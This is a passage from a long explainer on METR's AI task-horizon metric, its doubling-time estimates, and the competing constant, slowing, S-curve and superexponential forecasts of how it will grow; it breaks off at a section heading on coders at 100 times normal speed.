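# Superexponential extrapolation of AI task horizons: the forecasts and their critics

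## What a task horizon is and how its doubling time is estimated

A task horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled person needs to do the task. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands, read the results and carry on over many steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

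METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates leading AI models, introduced the measurement in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the horizon of the best available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to The Indian Express, AI researchers and Wall Street investors now study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up. Forecasters also use the trend to estimate when the horizon will reach a month or a year of human working time. Their estimates depend on the doubling time, which is the calendar time the horizon takes to double, and above all on whether the doubling time stays constant.

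### Timing the tasks on people

METR first assembles tasks and finds out how long they take people. The original suite held 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a developer between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four. Kwa and colleagues wrote these because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scores zero on every task in the other two collections, so the trend could not have reached back to 2019 without them. To avoid biasing the selection, they wrote the SWAA tasks before testing any model on them.

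Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to 30 hours. In an easy one, the agent must find a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute one, it must write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour one, it must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. The remaining seven tasks form RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. A program scores every task.

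Professionals with about five years' experience on average supplied the human times. On the longer tasks, they worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which suits times that vary by multiples. They had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

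These choices affect all the numbers that follow. Dropping the failed attempts makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because people often failed at the long ones. The timed professionals were also unfamiliar with the material. On a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable freelancer two hours on their first day, though someone who knows the project might finish it in ten minutes.

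METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had human timings for only five of those 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost every task. METR's November 2026 revision appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

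### From pass rates to a horizon

Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task and p is the predicted chance of success. Fitting the curve means choosing h and β to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β).

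In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a slope β of about 0.86. A model with that slope has a 64% chance of completing tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and a 36% chance of completing tasks twice as long, so its success rate falls gradually around the horizon.

The horizon is a point on a fitted curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first describes it more loosely, as the longest task a model can complete, and then explains the regression. The two can differ considerably. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

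One curve with two adjustable numbers has to fit tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours, so odd results at one end can shift the curve at the other. METR showed this in a modelling note using Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. This happened because occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are therefore not independent measurements, as one of the paper's main authors points out in a separate note for METR.

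### From horizons to a doubling time

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the date its developer announced the model, and fits a straight line to the points. If the logarithms are base 2, the slope of the line is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time in days is one divided by the slope.

The 2025 paper used 12 frontier models. The earliest, GPT-2, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3 had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or just under twelve doublings, in about six years. A line fitted to all 12 models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or growth of about 3.4 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. To get the interval, Kwa and colleagues randomly resampled their task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and measured how much the slope varied. The 80% horizons gave nearly the same doubling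 time, 204 days.

METR trusts the slope more than any individual horizon, with good reason. If METR picked tasks that AI finds unusually hard, every model's horizon would be too low, and the line would shift down but keep the same slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this view. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the entire calculation, including the failed attempts that METR discards, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less robust. A systematic timing error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

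ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR had stronger people working on the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks are longer than their ratings suggest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They also tried a linear trend and a hyperbola, but both fitted poorly. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation with only two parameters, and they thought that with 12 models, anything more elaborate would probably overfit, meaning it would follow noise in the data.

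### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours. The most common misreading is that an agent with this horizon can work unattended for two hours, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, and how long an agent can keep running is a separate question. If an agent worked through a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

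A model with a 50% horizon can pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its record on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it had passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Another attempt would therefore not have fixed many of its failures.

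A task horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but METR estimates that those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times lower, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. A 50% horizon is also little guide for work that is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more.

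### Exponential, superexponential, subexponential

Exponential growth, whether fast or slow, has a constant doubling time, so it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Growth is superexponential if the doubling time shrinks, so that the line bends upward, and subexponential if the doubling time lengthens, so that the line flattens but keeps rising. If L(t) is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon at time t, its slope L′(t) is the number of doublings per unit of time, and the doubling time is 1/L′(t).

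Suppose the first doubling takes four months. At a constant pace, three doublings take 12 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, three take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84 months. The table extends the calculation to more doublings and adds the case in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

| Doublings | Growth in horizon | Constant pace | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
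|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 12 months | 10.8 months | 13.2 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 20 months | 16.4 months | 24.4 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 40 months | 26.1 months | 63.7 months |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 80 months | 35.1 months | 229 months |

If the doubling time shrinks, the third doubling comes about five weeks earlier than it would if the doubling time were constant, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. The tenth doubling comes 14 months earlier.

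The shrinking doubling times of 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on have a finite sum of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the curve reaches infinity 40 months after it starts. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. On METR's definition, an infinite horizon means only that the AI can complete tasks at the stated success rate however long they take humans, which is far short of being able to do anything.

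Some superexponential curves give a finite horizon on every date. In a double exponential, for example, the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, so the doublings come faster and faster, but the horizon never becomes infinite. "Superexponential" names a family of curves, and a forecaster has to choose a specific one to get a date. Such a curve is also easy to confuse with a one-off change of pace, in which the trend on a log scale switches from one straight line to a steeper one, and the doubling time drops once and stays at its new value.

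The shape of the trend in task horizons also depends on whether human time measures difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting the data determine how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises with task length between roughly two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If a series of models improved at a steady rate, its horizon would grow quickly through the two-to-30-minute range, and progress would then appear to slow down.

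### Two reasons a doubling time can shrink

Arguments about superexponential growth often conflate a claim about how the horizon responds to effective compute with a claim about how fast effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

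Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles three times with each tenfold increase. The doubling time is then four months. It falls to three months if the next tenfold increase still takes a year but doubles the horizon four times, or if it doubles the horizon three times but takes only nine months. In general, doublings per year equal doublings per tenfold increase multiplied by tenfold increases per year, so the doubling time shrinks whenever that product grows.

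Because METR's chart plots horizons against release dates, the two cases would look identical on it, but they rest on different grounds. The first is that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less additional ability than going from one hour to two. The second depends on money, chips and the pace of research, any of which can slow down. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, and the automation of AI research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. An example of the second case may since have appeared at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR found models there improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason.

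The two effects can also cancel. If growth in effective compute slows enough, a horizon that curves upward when plotted against effective compute can still follow a straight line when plotted against calendar time.

### Why a few doublings matter

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much a forecast depends on the doubling time. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

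Forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon an AI needs before it can take over a programmer's job. Raising the requirement from a working month to a working year adds 3.6 doublings. This delays the forecast by 25 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, by 14 months if it doubles every four, and by even less if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Some forecasters extend the straight line or expect it to flatten. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, interprets the recent data as tenfold growth a year but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Others expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, most prominently the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Some critics also reject the starting point. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real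 research tasks that AI can handle.

The AI Futures Project's later model forecasts when the first "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. One of the model's parameters sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the task horizon is than the one before. The METR author who wrote the note on the horizon's limitations accepts that growth will probably become superexponential eventually, but he points out that there is little data on this parameter and that changing it alone can move the forecast arrival from 2028 to 2050.

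## The case for a constant doubling time or a coming slowdown

A forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time needs no parameter for how much easier each doubling gets. METR made that assumption in 2025, mainly because it had too few data points to support a more complicated one. Other researchers have since proposed a mechanism that would keep the doubling time constant. Some argue instead that progress sped up once, around 2024. Others argue that it will slow when developers exhaust a training method or can no longer expand their computing power as fast. Results from early 2026 have made several of these positions harder to defend.

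### The straight line

Kwa and colleagues considered three more elaborate types of curve and fitted none of them. A double exponential has an adjustable bend, and with almost no bend it matches an ordinary exponential. It can therefore never fit worse than an ordinary exponential, so a slightly better fit would be weak evidence that the trend bends. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Horizons showed no sign of levelling off, so Kwa and colleagues thought it essentially impossible to predict whether or when they would. The third type was a random-growth model that reaches infinity in a finite time, like one David Roodman had applied to economic data, but such models often give very wide ranges of dates.

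The best support for a constant pace came from older AI models. On the longer tasks alone, models from 2023 to 2025 doubled their horizons about every 172 days, but the error bars were wide because there were so few models, and the 2024 models alone suggested a doubling every three months. Adding tasks that take only a few seconds extended the series back to 2019 and gave a doubling time of 207 days. This was within the margin of error of the 172-day estimate, so the recent trend roughly matched several earlier years of progress.

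Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. New employees start to be useful after roughly that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires. The trend line reaches one month in mid-2029. The paper's discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although its introduction puts the late end at mid-2031. They calculated the interval by varying their data 10,000 times, for instance by resampling tasks and adding noise to the human times. It leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work. They considered these the larger part of their uncertainty. They also expected the line to bend upward eventually, because an AI that could do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon.

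Researchers still extrapolate from a constant doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, uses one trend line for models since 2019 and another for models since 2023 to estimate when horizons will reach a working day, week, month and year if the trend continues. It excludes models with horizons above 16 hours. This is reasonable because METR has few tasks that long, but it removes the newest models, which would be the first to show a change in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also accept the exponential growth, despite their doubts about how evenly human time measures difficulty. They point out that METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so its method does not assume exponential growth.

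If new models kept landing above the trend line, at least its slope would have to be wrong. OpenAI's o3 was already above the line in 2025 by more than Kwa and colleagues could easily attribute to chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR staff member writes that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that their own prediction in January was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the staff member now guesses that horizons will pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

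If horizons had grown from o3's 110 minutes at the old pace, doubling every seven months, they would have reached about five hours by that February. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is slightly above the old trend. But the estimates are very imprecise. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave an interval from under two hours to over 20. The seven-month doubling time looks too long for the newest models, but their horizons could still be growing with a shorter, constant doubling time.

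### A fixed chance of failing

A straight line describes the trend without explaining it. It also doesn't explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one by doing eight hours of work twice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work a task requires, and that one failure ruins the whole task.

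Suppose a task has n steps and the agent fails each with probability q, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability (1 − q)^n. The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this equals one half:

n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 0.69 / q

An agent that fails 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 138 steps.

The same result holds without dividing the task into steps. If an agent fails at a constant rate r per minute of human time, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−rt), which falls to one half at t = ln 2 / r. Ord calls this time the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing two in a row, so it can't reach 50% on a two-day task by working through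 it one day at a time.

Now suppose developers halve the failure rate every D months, starting from r₀. After m months the rate is r₀ · 2^(−m/D), and the horizon is

(ln 2 / r₀) · 2^(m/D)

If the failure rate r halves every D months, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every D months. A steady proportional fall in the failure rate is therefore enough to produce METR's straight line. The horizon at any success rate p is ln(1/p) / r, so it doubles equally fast at every p, which would explain why METR found almost the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%.

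The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The table uses a 50% horizon of 12 hours as an example. The delays are Ord's and assume a seven-month doubling time.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours | Delay in reaching a given length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours | 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours | 2 years |
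| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes | 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute | 6 years |

Ord drew his curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others. His curves have one adjustable number per agent, while METR's have two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison and called the evidence merely suggestive.

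People do not fit the pattern of a constant failure rate. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would put their success rate at about 0.4% for 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing their mistakes. The result could also come from mixing people of different ability, because a mixture of exponential curves declines more slowly than a single one.

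An 80% horizon much shorter than a third of the 50% horizon would count against this account. In 2025 it was between a sixth and a quarter. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at little more than one hour, while Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours. Much of that gap comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, the 50% horizon is about four times the 80% horizon, rather than about ten times.

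Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed failure rate. At a fixed rate, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should complete only 21% of 30-minute tasks, because it has 15 times as many minutes in which to fail. Ord allows that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, which could explain such departures, but then a single half-life no longer describes what an agent can do.

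### One change of pace around 2024

Ord's model does not specify how fast developers reduce the failure rate. If a new training method made the failure rate fall faster from a certain date, METR's chart would show a straight line that became steeper at that date and then stayed straight. Kwa and colleagues saw a hint of such a change in the data for 2024 and 2025, but they had only seven frontier models from those years and left a formal test to later work.

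They suggested that the cause was reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which a developer has a model attempt many multi-step tasks and reinforces the behaviour that led to success. They warned that the gain could be "a one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit", after which growth would slow again, but on balance they expected the training to raise the growth rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. On three of the four measures of ability that Epoch AI examined, including METR's horizon, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later results best, although other curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three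 times as fast. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so the data can't isolate one cause.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models to work under such limits, which would make the 2024 break partly a result of what developers chose to train for. However, it had only a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

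The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the doubling time will lengthen from about three and a half months back to seven in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it took up little of their computing budget, but can't keep multiplying it once it makes up a sizable share. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. That is a lead of roughly two years, which would stay the same after a slowdown.

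The measuring scale may have produced some of the apparent break. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and o1, released in December 2024, had one of 39 minutes. Between those releases, the best models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so small improvements could lengthen horizons a lot. But if the scale explained the whole break, growth should have slowed after o1, and horizons instead doubled more than four times in the 14 months to Opus 4.6.

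The 50% horizon therefore showed no slowdown up to February 2026, but the 80% horizon may have shown one. Commenters on the LessWrong post observed that 80% horizons rose steeply until o3 and then returned to about their earlier slope, with Opus 4.6 close to a line through o3 and GPT-5.2. If later models stay on that line, the one-time boost becomes more plausible. A second acceleration would count against a single break. Infobae reported METR's finding that models at Anthropic are improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, which may be a sign of such an acceleration.

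### Horizons that follow computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that computing power and horizons have both grown exponentially since 2019. If the first drives the second, a developer that can no longer expand its computing power as quickly will also see horizons grow more slowly. They write the horizon Y as a function of effective compute:

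Y = F(A · C)

C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of computing power E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^a

The exponent a measures how much additional experiments speed up progress, and b how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^a / A^b. That rate is steady only when A^b grows as fast as E^a, so algorithms end up improving at a/b times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

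growth rate of Y = c · (1 + a/b) · g

where c is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% increase in effective compute. Since Y and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, c must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate c at about 0.45, which means that each doubling of the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

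Whitfill and colleagues checked whether c is constant on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so if c is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did so over four orders of magnitude, and one common slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models fell somewhat below the line. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

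The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which the company's computing power grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon must grow more to reach one month, so more of its growth falls in the years of slower computing growth.

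All this assumes that computing power, not a shortage of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. The assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Large numbers of AI systems doing research would change it more, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a singularity begins.

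A change in the pace of horizon growth without a matching change in compute would count against the theory, and this seems to have happened in 2024 and 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that horizons began to grow faster although spending on compute did not. The 2033 date also looks less plausible now. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 3.8 doublings short of a working month, and even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would get there in spring 2028, about when the assumed slowdown begins. The forecast for 80% reliability has held up better. The 80% horizon, at just over an hour, is still about seven doublings short of a working month, and at the old pace roughly half of those would come after the start of 2028.

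### S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve directly to the horizons of 15 leading models. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, is 6 June 2025, about eight months before the paper was published in February 2026.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured errors on the horizons themselves, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, the early models, with horizons of seconds or a few minutes, hardly matter, and the latest few determine the curve. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than METR's exponential, and Ge and colleagues used the same data to fit the curves and to judge them. They acknowledge that the comparison is not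 fair.

Their second model treats a horizon as the product of basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves first grows exponentially, then slows as one component after another levels off, and finally stops growing. In their fit, basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Under this model, exponential growth continues only if developers find another advance as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues say the data can't show whether they will.

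They offer the model as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. The conference version, *Position*, makes a more confident claim in its title, that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but its abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds to the argument that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. It accepts this, since no process can grow forever, but treats it as a poor answer to someone who expects AI to reach a high level soon, because it doesn't show when growth will end. To estimate that, a forecaster needs either data that have already begun to flatten or a reason to expect a particular limit.

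The single S-curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best horizons in June 2025 were around two hours, so the implied ceiling is about four hours. METR's entire interval for Opus 4.6 lies above that. The two-part model allows longer horizons, but it stays near METR's exponential until July 2026, so a model far above that line in February is also evidence against it. METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May, just before the predicted plateau. Kinniment and colleagues, describing METR's newer suite of longer tasks, report that capabilities are still improving rapidly.

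## The case for a doubling time that keeps shrinking

When METR's paper came out in March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* appeared a few weeks later, commented that the trend ought to be superexponential. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. He and his colleague Eli Lifland had roughly calculated that this would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028. By AGI he meant AI that can do tasks of any length as well as professionals can.

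Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine an AI that reliably does tasks that take a professional ten years. If the length of the tasks it could do doubled every six months, the AI would need four doublings, or two more years, to reach 160-year tasks. He found it hard to believe that this would take so long, because an AI that can manage a ten-year project should have little left to learn about managing longer ones.

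Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and first doubles in four months. Under the 10% rule, a doubling takes less than a month by the time the horizon reaches ten years (about 20,000 working hours), a little over 14 doublings later. The four doublings from ten years to 160 then take about three months instead of 16. The whole series takes 40 months, which would run from March 2025 to July 2028. If the first doubling takes seven months, METR's long-run figure, the series ends in early 2031, so the 2028 date depends on a fast start as well as a shrinking doubling time.

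One of the METR paper's authors replied that they basically agreed, but that such a forecast would have been too speculative for an academic paper. The data were not enough to determine whether each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the one before. At 20%, the horizon reaches infinity in 20 months instead of 40, in November 2026.

### The argument from infinite horizons

Kokotajlo's example is an informal version of an argument with three premises:

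1. At some date, developers will have an AI that completes every task human experts can complete, with a success rate of at least 80%.
2. That AI has an infinite 80% horizon, because its success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any length of task.
3. An exponential curve, however steep, is finite on every date.

The horizon must therefore outgrow every exponential by the time such an AI exists. Kwa and colleagues accept this, so they expected their line to bend upward eventually. They put the vertical asymptote at the date of deployment.

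If the horizon climbs to infinity by a finite date without a sudden jump, infinitely many doublings must fit in before that date. The doubling time must therefore approach zero by then, which is a stronger condition than shrinking. A double exponential has a shrinking doubling time but stays finite on every date, so it doesn't meet this condition.

But the argument barely constrains the horizon's path in the years before AGI. For example, the horizon could be the sum of a term that doubles every four months and a second term equal to one minute divided by the number of years left until AGI. The second term is 12 minutes a month before AGI and about six hours a day before. If the exponential term has reached thousands of hours by then, the curve looks like a straight line on METR's chart until the last day, but still reaches infinity at AGI. This curve is compatible with all three premises,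 though nobody expects progress to follow it.

The most detailed criticism of the AI Futures Project's forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Lifland's reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), defends superexponential growth but concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. His best guess is that it won't, because an AI's success rate on the longest tasks would then have to go from near zero to above 80% almost at once.

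### An argument that assumes AGI

The argument assumes that AGI will arrive, so it is not evidence about when. A forecaster might think a one-month horizon is enough for AGI and predict it for 2029 by extending METR's straight line. Learning that AGI has an infinite horizon should, if anything, make that forecast later, because the requirement is now harder to meet. Another forecaster who has separate reasons to expect AGI by 2030 can infer that the trend will bend before then, but the date comes from those reasons, not from the trend.

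Lifland's fallback argument has the same limitation. He allows that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at essentially every task, might have a finite horizon of a million or a billion years. In that case, he suggests estimating by other methods how much effective compute a superintelligence needs, and then observing that no exponential close to the past data reaches such a horizon by that level of compute.

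Whether this works depends on the outside estimate. A million working years is about 27 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. If effective compute keeps growing steadily, a horizon that doubles every four months reaches that length in 2035, and one that doubles every seven months reaches it in 2042. A billion years takes ten more doublings, so the four-month pace gets there in 2038. A plain exponential is therefore too slow only for people who already expect superintelligence before the mid-2030s.

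### Human time and intrinsic difficulty

Whether a horizon can be infinite depends on what "length" means. METR measures a task's length by the time people need to do it, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do everything people can do, even if it fails at countless harder tasks. Some people instead think of a long task as one with many steps or subtasks, which is a measure of intrinsic difficulty. An infinite horizon then looks absurd, since even a very capable AI will find some tasks too hard.

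Chess shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose someone had recorded how long a grandmaster needed to think per move to beat the best chess program. That time would have risen steadily for decades, then suddenly become infinite around the time of IBM's Deep Blue, when no amount of thinking was enough. A direct measure of the programs' playing strength would have shown nothing unusual at that point.

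Lifland uses the human measure and adds two conditions that METR doesn't impose. The AI must finish as quickly as the median person at the company who does similar work. It must also use no more than a proportionate share of the company's computing power for automated work. The AI therefore gets more time and computing power for a longer task.

Even on the human measure, as titotal points out, Lifland and his co-forecasters wrote in their original forecast that it was unclear whether AI would ever have an infinite horizon. METR grades an AI on its absolute success rate, not on whether it beats people. If the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it did for METR's human contractors, it may eventually drop below any threshold.

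By December 2025, Lifland thought a superintelligence would more likely than not have an infinite horizon. In his *Response*, he considers three ways its success rate could change as tasks get longer. The rate could rise, because longer tasks give the AI more time and computing power to exploit its better planning. It could fall but level off above 80%. In either case, the 80% horizon is infinite. The rate could also drop below 80%, but only on extremely long tasks, making the horizon enormous but finite. Lifland considers this last possibility substantially less likely, though not negligible.

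An extension of Ord's half-life model shows what levelling off requires. Let r(s) be the risk per hour, after s hours of work, that the AI makes a mistake it never repairs. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is

p(t) = e^(−R(t)), where R(t) is the total of r(s) from 0 to t

The chance of success stays at or above 80% for tasks of every length only if the total risk, added up over an unlimited number of hours, never exceeds ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The table compares three cases that all start with a risk of 1% per hour.

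| How the hourly risk changes | r(s) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 0.01 | 22 hours |
| It falls in proportion to time worked | 0.01 / (1 + s) | about 2.4 million working years |
| It falls with the square of time worked | 0.01 / (1 + s)² | infinite |

Any fixed minimum risk of an irreparable mistake makes the horizon finite. The horizon can be infinite only if that risk keeps falling as a project goes on, for example because the AI checks earlier work and has time to redo it. People may already do this to some extent, which is one explanation for Ord's finding that a constant failure rate doesn't fit human performance.

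### Coders at 100 times normal speed

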